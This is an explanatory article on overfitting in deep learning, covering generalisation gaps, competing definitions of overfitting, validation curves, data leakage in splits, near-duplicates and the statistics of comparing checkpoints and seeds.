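# Overfitting in deep learning: what it means, how validation curves detect it, and why the signals disagree

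## Training error, validation error and test error

An overfitted model matches its training examples closely but predicts poorly on new ones. Statisticians measured this effect in simple regression models well before deep learning. It also occurs in neural networks, where it is harder to recognise.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps so that the network's outputs move closer to known answers. A network that sorts photographs takes in pixels and gives a probability for each possible label. Its owners already have labels for the training photographs, but they want to use the network on photographs that nobody has labelled, and they can only estimate how well it will do on those.

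### Error on new data and error on the training data

A loss function scores one prediction against the right answer, with low scores for good predictions. Classification uses two. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus that. Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6, so one confident mistake can add more to the total loss than forty good predictions. Training normally minimises cross-entropy because a tiny change in the weights usually flips no label, which leaves the 0-1 loss unchanged and gives the optimiser no direction to move in.

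Suppose that examples are pairs (x, y), an input and its label, drawn independently from a distribution that nobody knows. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, define the risk of a model f as its expected loss over that distribution, and the empirical risk as its average loss over the n examples in hand:

R(f) = E[ℓ(y, f(x))]

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

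R is the model's expected error on new data, and R̂ is its training error, computed on the training examples. We can compute R̂ in one pass over the training data, but we can't calculate R without knowing the data distribution.

If a model were fixed before anyone saw the data, its training error would be a fair estimate of its expected error. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes that the empirical risk of any fixed hypothesis is an unbiased estimator of its true risk, meaning that it is right on average over many possible samples. The estimate also converges quickly as the sample grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a fixed classifier's error rate on N independent examples differs from the expected rate by ε or more. The bound is 2·exp(−2Nε²),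 which is about 10% for 150 examples and a difference of ten percentage points.

This argument fails once a model has been fitted to the examples, because training picks weights that give a low loss on them. We would therefore expect a low training loss whether or not the model has found anything general. For example, there are 4,096 ways to label twelve images with two possible labels. If we have one classifier for each way, exactly one of them gets all twelve images right, even if coin tosses decided the true labels. That classifier has zero training error, but its expected error could be anything.

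Training error therefore tends to underestimate true error, by an amount that depends on how much freedom the model has relative to the data, as Efron found in *How Biased Is the Apparent Error Rate of a Prediction Rule?* (1986). In one example, a two-parameter logistic regression predicted the success of a football player's 100 field-goal kicks from their distance. It got 31 wrong, and Efron estimated that this error rate, 0.310, was too low by only 0.012. On a random 20 of the kicks, the same kind of model got 8 wrong, and the estimated bias rose to 0.066. In a simulation with 20 observations per trial, where the true error was known, the true rate averaged 0.342 and the training rate 0.254. Efron's true error is measured on fresh outcomes at the same inputs, which is an easier target than wholly new inputs. According to his formula, the bias depends on how much each label affects the model's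 prediction for that same example, so a network that can fit any labels is close to the worst case.

### The three data sets

The usual remedy is to measure the loss on examples that were not used to fit the model. Schmidt (2023) explains in *Testing for Overfitting* that the trained model is fixed with respect to these held-out examples, so the law of large numbers applies to its losses on them. Schmidt also warns that using the held-out examples to choose between models brings back the original problem, because the choice then depends on those examples.

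Practitioners therefore split the data three ways. The training set is used to fit the weights. The validation set guides choices during development, such as the network's architecture, the length of training and the hyperparameters (settings, such as the step size, that training does not adjust). The test set is kept aside for a final estimate. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a course text, gives typical shares of about 70%, 20% and 10%, and instructs readers to use the test set only once, at the end. Validation error and test error both estimate the expected error, but the test error is more trustworthy, provided that nobody has used it to make choices.

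Training runs for a number of epochs, each of which is one pass through the training set. From time to time, the training program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a model with its own training error and validation error, so a long run produces a series of models to choose from.

The generalisation gap is the expected error minus the training error. In practice, people estimate it by using the validation or test error in place of the expected error. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, explains that the gap matters because expected error is training error plus the gap, so once optimisation has made the training error small, only the gap remains a concern. The book also mentions "excess risk" as another name for the gap, but that term is better kept for the difference between a model's expected loss and the lowest expected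 loss that any predictor could achieve.

### The textbook curve

A validation curve plots the validation loss after each epoch against training time. The standard picture of overfitting adds the training loss to the same axes. *Overfitting*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes two curves that behave alike at first, until the validation loss starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling or levels off.

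The classical explanation is a thought experiment about bias and variance, which the course text on economics and finance traces to work by Geman and colleagues in 1992. Let y = f(x) + ε, where f is the true relationship and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Draw many training sets of the same size, fit a model to each, and compare the predictions f̂(x) at a single input x. Write f̄(x) for their average. The expected squared error on a new outcome is then

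E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

The first term is noise that no model can remove. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the difference between the average prediction and the truth. The third is the variance, the scatter of the predictions from one training set to another. *Error and Validation* (2014), a set of Carnegie Mellon University lecture notes, derives the formula in two steps. The first step subtracts and adds f(x) inside the square. The noise in the new observation has mean zero and is independent of the fitted model, so the cross term vanishes and σ² separates out. The second step subtracts and adds f̄(x) in the remaining term, and the cross term vanishes again because the predictions average to f̄(x).

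Nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts by averaging the labels of the k closest training points, illustrates the difference between training error and test error. With k = 1, the model copies the closest label, including its noise. Its training error is zero, since each training point is its own nearest neighbour. If the label noise has variance σ², the expected squared error on new data is about 2σ² even where the bias is negligible, with one σ² from the new outcome and another from the copied label. With k = 25, the contribution from the training labels shrinks to σ²/25, but the bias grows because the average includes more distant points, where the true function f may differ.

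*Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) states that underfitting typically goes with a large bias and can result from too little training, whereas an overfitted model has fitted the noise in a finite sample and has a large variance. The same distinction applies over the course of training. In early epochs, the model learns patterns that most examples share, and both training and validation loss fall. Later, much of the remaining training loss comes from the peculiarities of single examples, including wrong labels. Fitting those lowers the training loss but makes the predictions depend more on which examples happened to be in the training set.

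The bias-variance explanation of overfitting is plausible, but it is less rigorous than the formula makes it seem. The decomposition into squared bias, variance and noise holds for squared loss, but cross-entropy and 0-1 loss don't split up so neatly. The formula also averages over many training sets, while a single run uses only one. It doesn't include training time, so the claim that more epochs mean more variance is an added assumption.

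### A run on twelve images

Birchfield (2026) deliberately produces the textbook overfitting curve in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, a set of lecture notes with runnable code, written largely by an AI model under Birchfield's direction. A network learns to tell a plus sign from a circle in small, noisy synthetic images. The training set has only 12 images, while the validation set has 150 so that the validation figures are fairly steady. The network is convolutional (a standard design for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture) and large for so little data. Training lasts 400 epochs, each of which is a single update to the weights using all 12 training images.

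By the end of training, the network correctly labels all 12 training images and 109 of the 150 validation images (72.7%), so the estimated generalisation gap is 27.3 percentage points. The validation loss reaches its minimum of 0.456 at epoch 277 and then rises to 0.573 by epoch 400, while the training loss keeps falling towards zero.

Birchfield interprets the rise in validation loss to mean that every epoch after the low point made the network more confidently wrong about images it had not seen. The rise is large, about a quarter of the minimum, but the final loss is still below 0.693, the loss of a network that ignores the image and always answers "fifty-fifty". Birchfield gives the validation accuracy for the end of the run but not for epoch 277, so the published figures don't show whether the network got more labels wrong.

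The same chapter shows that training accuracy can stay the same while validation accuracy improves. Birchfield repeated the run with 20 randomly flipped and rotated copies of each training image, and validation accuracy rose to 95.3%. Using weight decay (a penalty on large weights) instead raised it to 84.0%. Training accuracy was 100% in all three runs.

A smaller gap is not a safe guide either, because the gap can shrink when the training score falls, even if the validation score doesn't improve. In a later experiment, Birchfield trained a network on 80 real photographs of cats and trucks, averaging the results over three random starts. Without any remedy for overfitting, training accuracy was 100% and validation accuracy was 78.8%. With weight decay, they fell to 94.6% and 75.9%, so the gap narrowed from 21.2 points to 18.7 while validation accuracy got slightly worse. Three starts are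 too few to draw much from a three-point difference in validation accuracy.

### Why large networks strain the picture

Full-sized deep networks can memorise full-sized data sets, just as almost any network can memorise twelve images. They have enough parameters to fit any labelling of their training data, even random labels. Infinitely many settings of the weights then give zero training error, and many of those settings predict badly on new data, as *Compressive Sensing* (2026) points out. Yet the settings that training reaches often predict well.

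Classical theory has little to offer here, and a short calculation shows why. For a finite collection of H classifiers, *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that with probability at least 1 − δ every one of them has a gap, in either direction, of at most

√[(log 2H + log 1/δ) / 2N]

This bound holds for every classifier in the collection at once, so it covers one chosen after seeing the data. If the collection contains one classifier for each of the 2ᴺ labellings of N training examples, the bound never drops below √(log 2 / 2), or about 0.59, however large N is. For a network with zero training error, it would guarantee only that the error rate on new data is at most about 59%, when tossing a coin gives 50%. The bound is true but useless here, because counting the labellings a network could have fitted cannot show whether it generalises well.

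Counting parameters is no better. The same book gives the example of a classifier that takes the sign of sin(ax), where a is the only adjustable parameter. Any number of points can be placed on a line so that, whatever labels they are given, some value of a reproduces those labels.

The textbook curve also has a version with model size on the horizontal axis, and there is direct evidence against the simple trade-off it shows. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, observe that practitioners train very rich models until they fit the data exactly, which classical thinking would count as overfitting, and that these models often reach high accuracy on test data. They also found that performance can improve as capacity grows past the point of exact fit. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, found no trade-off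 between bias and variance as networks got wider, and argued that textbooks and lectures need revising. Overfitting does happen, as the twelve images show, but a perfect training score is weak evidence of it.

Anyone training a network has to decide whether fitting the training data more closely has stopped improving its performance on new data, or has begun to harm it. They can look at the training error, the generalisation gap, the validation loss and the accuracy on held-out examples, but these measures can support different conclusions about the same checkpoint. For example, suppose a network is choosing between two labels for an image, and its probability for the correct label falls from 0.4 to 0.01. It misclassifies the image both times, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its cross-entropy on that image becomes about five times as high.

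## Four meanings of overfitting

"The network overfits" can mean any of four things. The network may do much better on its training data than on new data. A better model may have been available, perhaps at an earlier checkpoint. The network may have fitted noise, such as wrong labels. Or the score used to choose the network may no longer predict how well it does on new data. These claims need different measurements, and a single training run can support some but not others.

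In an invented example, network A learns to classify images from 10,000 labelled ones, of which 200 (2%) have the wrong label. Checkpoint C is a copy of A's weights from earlier in the same training run. Network B is much smaller and learns from the same images. The test set has 2,000 images, all with correct labels.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (end of training) | 100% | 95% | 5 points |
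| C (earlier checkpoint of A) | 98% | 95.6% | 2.4 points |
| B (smaller network) | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

### A large generalisation gap

*Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (Curth, 2024) cites a 1997 definition by Efron and Tibshirani in which the amount of overfitting is the generalisation gap. Estimating this gap requires only a training score and a held-out score.

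Sources don't agree on how large a gap must be to count as overfitting. The textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, in an excerpt on Manning's *concept overfitting in category python* page, gives 98.9% training accuracy and 97.8% test accuracy as an example of overfitting. If that 1.1-point gap is the threshold, A and C overfit, and B falls short by 0.1 points. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* chapter is stricter. It defines overfitting as "fitting closer to our training data than to the underlying distribution", which is true of nearly every trained network.

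The gap doesn't measure how good the model is. Choosing the network with the smallest gap would mean choosing B, which is 16 points less accurate than A on new images. Beer describes a real case in *Revisiting the bias variance tradeoff*. A random forest (an average of many decision trees) predicted which patients would be referred to the emergency room, and did much better on its training data than on its test data. The forest still beat models with no gap, such as logistic regression, but Beer's colleagues disagreed about whether the gap was bad.

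Once the training error is zero, the gap equals the test error and adds no information. Wrong training labels also inflate the gap. A's training accuracy counts 200 images as correct because A repeats their wrong labels. Against the correct labels, its training accuracy would be 98% and its gap 3 points.

The gap is most useful for deciding what to try next. B misclassifies a fifth of its training images, so a larger network or longer training might help. A's training accuracy has no room to improve, so more training images, altered copies of the existing ones, or corrected labels are more promising.

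### A better model was available

Mitchell (1997), in *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of slides for the textbook *Machine Learning*, defines overfitting by comparing two models. Let H be the set of models that a learning method can choose from, and D the data distribution. A model h in H overfits the training data if H contains another model h′ such that

error_train(h) < error_train(h′) and error_D(h) > error_D(h′).

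This means h fits the training data better than h′ but does worse on the whole distribution. If we use test error to estimate error_D, A overfits relative to C because its training error is lower (0% against 2%) and its test error is higher (5% against 4.4%). A does not overfit relative to B, which has higher training error and higher test error.

Mitchell illustrates the idea with a decision tree that predicts from the weather whether someone will play tennis. The tree fits 14 days of records and predicts "yes" for sunny days with normal humidity. Mitchell then adds a noisy fifteenth record, a hot, windy, sunny day with normal humidity and the label "no". The two earlier records in that branch were a cool day and a mild day, both "yes", so the learning algorithm can fit the new one by splitting on temperature. The enlarged tree predicts "no" for every hot, sunny day with normal humidity.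 It makes no training errors, while the old tree makes one. If the new label was a mistake, the old tree has the lower true error and the enlarged tree overfits. Lecture notes by Riddle (1999) give the same definition and list noise and too few training examples as causes of overfitting.

The definition depends heavily on H. A rich enough H contains a model that misclassifies every training image but classifies every other possible image correctly. That model has a training error of 100% and a true error of almost zero, so every imperfect network, including B, would overfit relative to it. The definition is only useful if we restrict H to models that someone could actually have picked.

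The checkpoints of a single run are one such set. In *Forget Me Not*, Stern, Corn and Weinshall (2025) write acc(e, T) for the accuracy on test set T after epoch e, and E for the last epoch. They first define overfitting at epoch e as acc(e, T) ≥ acc(E, T), and later use a strict inequality. The strict version is better because the last epoch always ties with itself, so the first version would find overfitting in every run. By the strict test, A overfits by 0.6 points, and its owners should consider deploying C instead.

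They should also check that the difference isn't due to chance, since 0.6 points is only 12 test images. Suppose only C is right on 36 images and only A is right on 24. If the checkpoints were equally good, chance would still split those 60 images at least that unevenly about 15% of the time.

Comparing checkpoints also can't show whether a different training run would have produced a better model. Because the comparison uses total accuracy, it misses images that the network first classified correctly and later got wrong. Stern and colleagues treat this forgetting as a separate form of overfitting.

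### The model has fitted noise

In lecture slides on decision trees, Moore says that a learning algorithm overfits if it "fits noise". In the example, one input bit determines the output, but a quarter of the records have a corrupted output. A tree that splits only on the useful bit predicts the majority output in each branch, and is wrong on about a quarter of the test records. A tree that also splits on irrelevant bits can isolate single training records and copy their outputs. It is then wrong whenever either the training record or the test record is corrupted, but not both, which happens with probability 2 × ¼ × ¾, or three eighths.

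Overall training accuracy often doesn't show whether a network has fitted noise. C could have reached 98% by fitting all 9,800 correct labels and none of the 200 wrong ones, or by learning many of the wrong labels while missing some difficult images with correct labels. To find out, we have to measure accuracy separately on the images with correct labels and those with wrong labels.

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, after giving about 30% of the training images a randomly chosen wrong label. Throughout training, they scored the correctly labelled images separately from the mislabelled ones, which they scored against both the wrong labels and the original ones. For the first 100 epochs, the largest network learned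 only the correct labels. Between epochs 100 and 7,000, it also learned the wrong ones, and its test loss rose. Its test loss then fell again, even though it had fitted the wrong labels.

By the end, all three networks had fitted the wrong labels about equally well, but the smallest network's test loss had risen without recovering, while the middle one's had never risen. So evidence that a network has fitted noise doesn't show how much harm the noise has done.

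In most data sets, nobody knows which labels are wrong. Regression sometimes offers another test, because scientists often know how precise their measurements are. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) advises comparing the model's errors on the data with the measurement uncertainty. Errors that are significantly smaller than the uncertainty indicate that the model is fitting random fluctuations, but slightly smaller errors are normal. If a linear regression has the right form, with p fitted coefficients, n data points and noise variance σ², its mean squared training error is σ²(1 − p/n) on average. With 10 coefficients and 100 points, that is 10% below the noise variance.

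A clearly overfits in this sense, because a network with 100% training accuracy must have reproduced all 200 wrong labels. Its owners can't find those labelling mistakes by comparing A's predictions with the training labels, since the two always match. The training accuracy doesn't show how many of A's 100 test errors come from the wrong labels.

### The score no longer predicts new data

A score can also mislead when people use it to choose a model. Lecture notes from the University of Edinburgh explain that a model selected from many variants often did well by chance, so it will often perform worse later. In this case the estimate of the model's performance is wrong, though the model may be perfectly good.

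Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, adopt this meaning outright: "Overfitting is an inflated generalization estimate". They trained a pool of models with different hyperparameters, picked one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared the two on the test set:

Δ = (test accuracy of the model picked on the test set) − (test accuracy of the model picked on the validation set).

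Δ can never be negative, because the first model is by definition the best in the pool on that test set. Their finding that all 40 models they evaluated overfit was therefore nearly guaranteed. The size of Δ is more informative, and it was often small compared with other random variation, such as that from how the data was split.

The figures for A, B and C don't show whether a score is inflated. If A's owners chose C because it had the highest test accuracy of 50 checkpoints, its 95.6% is probably a little too high. To find out, they would need to test C on fresh images. With 2,000 images, the new estimate would have a standard error of about half a percentage point, so a score of 95.1% would be weak evidence of inflation, while 93% would be strong evidence. The result would affect which accuracy figure they should publish, but C could still be the best checkpoint to deploy.

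Performance can drop on new data because the data has changed, even without selection. Pintelas and Livieris (2026), in *GeNeX*, distinguish "training overfitting", where training performance is far above validation performance but validation and test performance are close, from "validation overfitting", where validation performance is far above test performance. They count changes in the data among the causes of validation overfitting. But if a hospital buys a new scanner, accuracy may fall even for a model that nobody selected. Isolating the effect of selection requires fresh examples from the same distribution as the old ones.

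### Why counting parameters fails

In an older statistical definition, a model overfits if it has more parameters than the data justify. This makes sense for simple curve fitting. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a polynomial of degree K − 1 can pass through K data points exactly, and that it then also fits their statistical fluctuations.

This definition doesn't work for deep networks. A and C have the same number of weights, so a parameter count can't distinguish them. If A has too many weights for 10,000 images, then by this definition it was overfitted before it had learned anything. The definition also conflicts with the evidence from Belkin and colleagues that models can improve as they grow past the size needed to fit the training data exactly.

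The number of parameters limits what a model could fit, but its error on new data depends on which of the possible fits training selects. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, demonstrates this with a polynomial whose higher-order coefficients carry a heavier penalty. To fit it, training minimises

−log p(y | f(x)) + Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1,

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. If the points lie on a straight line, the higher terms add to the penalty without improving the fit, so they stay near zero. If the data are more complicated, the polynomial can use them. Wilson's 150th-order polynomial of this kind gives a reasonable description of simple data, yet it can also fit pure noise perfectly. In three further regression problems, Wilson found that a penalised 15th-order polynomial did as well as or better than both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial,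 whatever the size of the training set.

The same idea repairs the bound that was useless for large networks because it counted every labelling they could fit. Instead of counting classifiers, choose a weight P(h) for each one before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one. For the 0-1 loss, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log 1/P(h) + log 1/δ) / 2n].

If a program can compress a trained classifier to k bits, we can give it a weight of roughly 2⁻ᵏ. Ignoring the small δ term, a classifier that compresses to one bit per training example has a margin of 0.59, as bad as before. One that compresses to a hundredth of a bit per example has a margin of about 0.06. The formula doesn't include the number of parameters in the network.

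Wilson adds the preference for simple polynomials by hand. Ordinary training seems to produce a similar preference in deep networks, but *Compressive Sensing* notes that theory has so far explained this only partly, and for simplified models.

Counting parameters differently might preserve the older definition of overfitting. In *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023), Curth and two co-authors replaced the number of parameters with an "effective" number, which reflects how strongly predictions depend on individual training labels. For nearest-neighbour regression that averages k of n labels, the effective number is n/k. In double descent, test error rises as a model gains parameters and then falls again. When they plotted test error against the effective number instead, the curves for decision trees, boosting and linear regression each returned to a single U shape. But the effective number depends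 on how a model makes its predictions as well as on its size, so nobody can calculate it from the architecture before training.

### Conflicting uses in recent papers

Some papers define overfitting in one way and test for it in another. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026) defines it as a large generalisation gap, but describes its typical sign as training error that keeps falling while validation error stays constant or rises. If validation error stays constant, the gap grows even though no earlier checkpoint had a lower validation error. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) first defines overfitting in terms of noise, then describes the perfect fit in practice as the point where the model's convergence to the training data and its convergence to the underlying distribution are closest. An untrained network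 would also meet this criterion, because it has converged to neither.

Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026) use "overfitting" in two senses in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*. The first is training past the peak in test accuracy. The second, used in their theory, is the learned predictor's error minus the lowest error of any predictor in the region that training can reach. They can analyse this difference because they specify the data distribution themselves, whereas nobody knows the lowest achievable error for real photographs.

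Kubo and colleagues describe the rise in their largest network's test loss as overfitting, and its later recovery as "benign overfitting", the usual name for fitting noisy data exactly while still predicting well. Curth prefers "benign interpolation", arguing that papers on benign overfitting use "overfitting" to mean interpolation, whereas the word already implies poor predictions. Curth's objection to the phrase follows from the dictionary definition Curth quotes, but not from Efron and Tibshirani's. If 2% of labels are wrong in new data as well, even the best possible classifier will disagree with about 2% of them, so any network with zero training error has a gap of at least about two points between training and test error, however well it predicts.

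*Relative Overfitting and Accept-Reject Framework* (2025) uses the word even more broadly. It describes large language models as "relatively overfitting" compared with small ones, and attributes this mainly to the large models' ability to capture fine details of the target distribution, which most researchers would consider an advantage.

Such differences can make compatible findings look contradictory. Stern and colleagues write that overfitting over the course of training is almost never observed in deep networks, while Fregonara and colleagues found overfitting in every model they evaluated. Both can be true of the same network. Its test accuracy may rise until the last epoch even if its developers chose its hyperparameters on the test set and so reported too high a score.

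## Splitting the data and recording the curves

Almost every test for overfitting uses a held-out score, so the first decision is which examples to hold out. A bad split can hide overfitting completely, and more careful statistics won't reveal it.

### Choosing the split

A random split works when the examples are independent, as with photographs that different people took of different things, but it fails when some examples are related. Slices of one patient's brain scan all show the same anatomy, so a network that has trained on some of them can label the rest by recognising the patient.

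In *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification*, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues (2021) measured how much this matters by training networks to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, using flat slices of brain scans from 200 people. When they assigned slices to the training and test sets at random, one network reached 100% accuracy on the training slices and 99.0% on the test slices. When they kept all of a person's slices in the same set, training accuracy was still 100% but test accuracy fell to 68.9%. The generalisation gap was therefore about 31 points, compared with 1 point under the random split. They also gave each person a random diagnosis, so that there was nothing to learn. Splitting by slice still produced test accuracies of 94% to 96% on three networks, while splitting by person produced 49% to 53%, which is about chance.

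A leak of this kind also produces a healthy-looking curve. In *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024) cut brain-wave recordings from 98 people into two-second segments and trained a network to detect Alzheimer's disease. When they split the segments at random, test accuracy came close to its ceiling within 15 epochs and ended at 99.8%. When they held out whole people instead, it was 53.0%. The difference was smaller for a network that detected epileptic seizures (79.1% against 65.1%), probably because each patient's recording contains segments with both labels, so recognising the patient is not enough to predict the label. The team also reviewed 63 published studies and found that only 17 clearly avoided the leak.

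The inflation is often only a few points, which makes it harder to notice. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* estimates it at one to three points for a popular set of 10,015 skin images that show only 7,470 different lesions. *Automated Malaria Ring Form Classification in Blood Smear Images* cites earlier work in which accuracy was 98.6% with a random split and 95.9% with a split by patient, so the error rate was nearly three times as high with the split by patient. The information needed for a better split is often available. According to *MalariaNet*, researchers usually split a standard set of 27,558 malaria cell images at random, although every filename identifies the slide that the cell came from.

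The right group to hold out depends on how people will use the network. If a seizure detector is for new patients, its developers should hold out whole patients. If a clinic will train a separate detector for each patient, it should hold out later recordings of the same patient. A network for new hospitals needs held-out hospitals, and one that grades essays by unfamiliar writers needs held-out writers. The validation set needs the same grouping as the test set. Otherwise the final test may be sound while the validation curve, which developers use to make every decision before that test, is far too optimistic.

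### Splitting by date

Networks that predict the future need a split by date. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026) asked AI agents to build models that rank futures contracts by their coming returns. Most agents chose their own validation method. The organisers scored the models on four later years of data that the agents could not check against, using the rank correlation between predictions and outcomes. Typical scores on those years were between 0.10 and 0.13.

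In 28 runs, the agent validated on randomly chosen days. In 26 of those, the validation score exceeded the private score by more than 0.2, a gap larger than the model's real performance. In the 115 runs that validated on a later period, the median difference was −0.009. Most of the models were sums of many small decision trees, not neural networks, but the leak was in the data. Each day's target covered about the next 20 trading days, so the targets for two neighbouring days shared about 19 of their 20 daily returns. Their input features were also nearly identical, so a model trained on Tuesday and Thursday already had almost all the information it needed to predict Wednesday's target.

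The remedy is to validate on a later block of time and leave a gap of at least the target's horizon between it and the training data. The organisers left a gap of 41 trading days for a target that took 21 days to resolve. In the runs where they prescribed validation on blocks of days with a gap, no agent's validation score was more than 0.049 too high.

A split by date can still mislead if the held-out period is unusual. The organisers also provided a practice year, correctly separated from the training data. In that year, 96% of the models scored below zero, but 98% scored above zero in all four later years. In a related experiment with 361 models, those that did better in the practice year tended to do worse afterwards (a rank correlation of −0.62). Some agents reversed their models' predictions to suit the practice year, and lost virtual money on 24 of the 25 bets they placed that way.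 Several held-out periods are safer than one, because a year contains many rows of data but perhaps only one kind of market.

### Near-duplicates

Even a collection of unrelated photographs may contain the same picture twice. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a companion set with 100 classes. Each set has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, taken from Tiny Images, a collection of about 80 million pictures gathered automatically through web image searches. Barz and Denzler trained a small network on the training images and used its internal features to find the closest training image to each test image. An annotator then inspected the pairs, starting with the closest, and stopped after 20 in a row were clearly different.

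"Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates" reports that 286 CIFAR-10 test images and 891 CIFAR-100 test images have a duplicate or very similar picture in the training set. The paper's headline figures of 3.3% and 10% are slightly higher because they also count duplicates within the test set. None of the CIFAR-10 pairs were exact copies, so a search for identical files would have missed them all. One network misclassified 26.1% of the full CIFAR-100 test set but only 2.9% of the images with duplicates.

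Barz and Denzler then replaced the duplicates with new images and tested six networks again. Error rates rose by an average of 0.41 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 points on CIFAR-100. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, with only one pair swapping places on CIFAR-10.

Leaked examples can raise accuracy by no more than their share of the test set, so the damage here was much smaller than with the brain scans, where nearly every test slice had related slices in the training set. The gain can also be close to zero. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) describes networks trained on some 300 million images and then adapted to smaller collections. Removing near-duplicates of the training images from those collections' test sets barely changed the results, possibly because the large collection used different labels, so remembering an image would not have supplied the answer.

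Developers should also look for duplicates first, then split the data, and only then make altered copies of the training images. If they make the copies before splitting, a rotated version of a test image can end up in the training set. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, adds that steps such as normalisation, feature selection and filling in missing values should also use only the training data.

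### How many validation examples

Let Xᵢ be 1 if the network labels validation example i correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be its true accuracy. Since Xᵢ² = Xᵢ, the variance of Xᵢ is p − p², or p(1 − p). If the n examples are independent, their variances add up to np(1 − p). The measured accuracy is the sum divided by n, so its variance is np(1 − p)/n², and its standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/n].

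At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 0.95 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.3 points for 10,000. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured 90% on 1,000 examples is compatible with a true accuracy from 88% to 92%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. For validation loss, the standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the losses on single examples. A few confident mistakes can make s large, so s is worth computing.

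Examples from the same group count for less. If each group has m examples and the results within a group have correlation ρ, then n examples are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The brain-wave recordings of Brookshire and colleagues were five minutes long, which makes about 150 segments per person and 14,700 in all. If the network were right or wrong about a whole person at once, ρ would be 1 and those segments would be worth 98 examples. Treating them as independent would give a 95% interval of less than one point either side of 53%. The published interval ran from 43.1% to 64.8%, though it also reflects differences between the networks trained for different parts of the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the statistics of language-model tests in more detail, including a correction for clustered questions.

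### Comparing two checkpoints

Two checkpoints scored on the same validation examples share most of their sampling error. If the validation set happens to contain many easy images, both scores go up. Subtracting one score from the other removes much of this shared error, so the formula for two independent scores overstates the uncertainty in the difference.

Suppose an early checkpoint gets 900 of 1,000 validation images right and a later one gets 915. If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is 1.3 points, so a difference of 1.5 points tells us little. But suppose we also know that only the later checkpoint is right on 25 images and only the earlier one on 10. Writing b and c for these two counts, the paired standard error is

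√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n,

which is 0.59 points. The difference is now two and a half standard errors. This calculation requires the prediction for every validation example at every checkpoint, so the training program should save them. It also assumes that we picked the two checkpoints in advance, since the best of fifty is likely to have been lucky.

For the same reason, a smooth validation curve may still be inaccurate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that a training curve uses the same questions at every step, so its fluctuations don't include the error from sampling those particular questions. The whole curve could be two points too high without any visible sign.

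Wang also shows how to detect smaller differences with a small test. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two language models typically need to differ by 11 points before an unpaired comparison is significant at the 5% level. A paired comparison needs 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each question reduces that to between 2 and 4. Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints can also help. When Wang compared two training runs on 500 software-repair tasks, averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. However, the average doesn't measure the performance of any single checkpoint that someone might deploy.

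### Why one run is not enough

Training a network involves random choices, such as its initial weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the seed determines these choices, so a different seed gives a different network. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that a language model trained with three different seeds scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on the same 500 mathematics problems. The sampling error of each score is only about 0.02, so the choice of seed affected the scores far more than the choice of problems did.

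The choice of seed can reverse a conclusion. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compared a language model's performance on 175 problems across three seeds after a form of self-training based on majority voting. With one seed, the model gained 20 problems and lost 11. With another, it gained 19 and lost 29, and with the third, it gained 18 and lost 24.

Some training is less erratic. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) estimates from repeated runs of small language models that the standard deviation of their loss across seeds is 0.0036 (in natural-log units, like the cross-entropy losses above). The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.005, so an improvement smaller than that could easily be chance.

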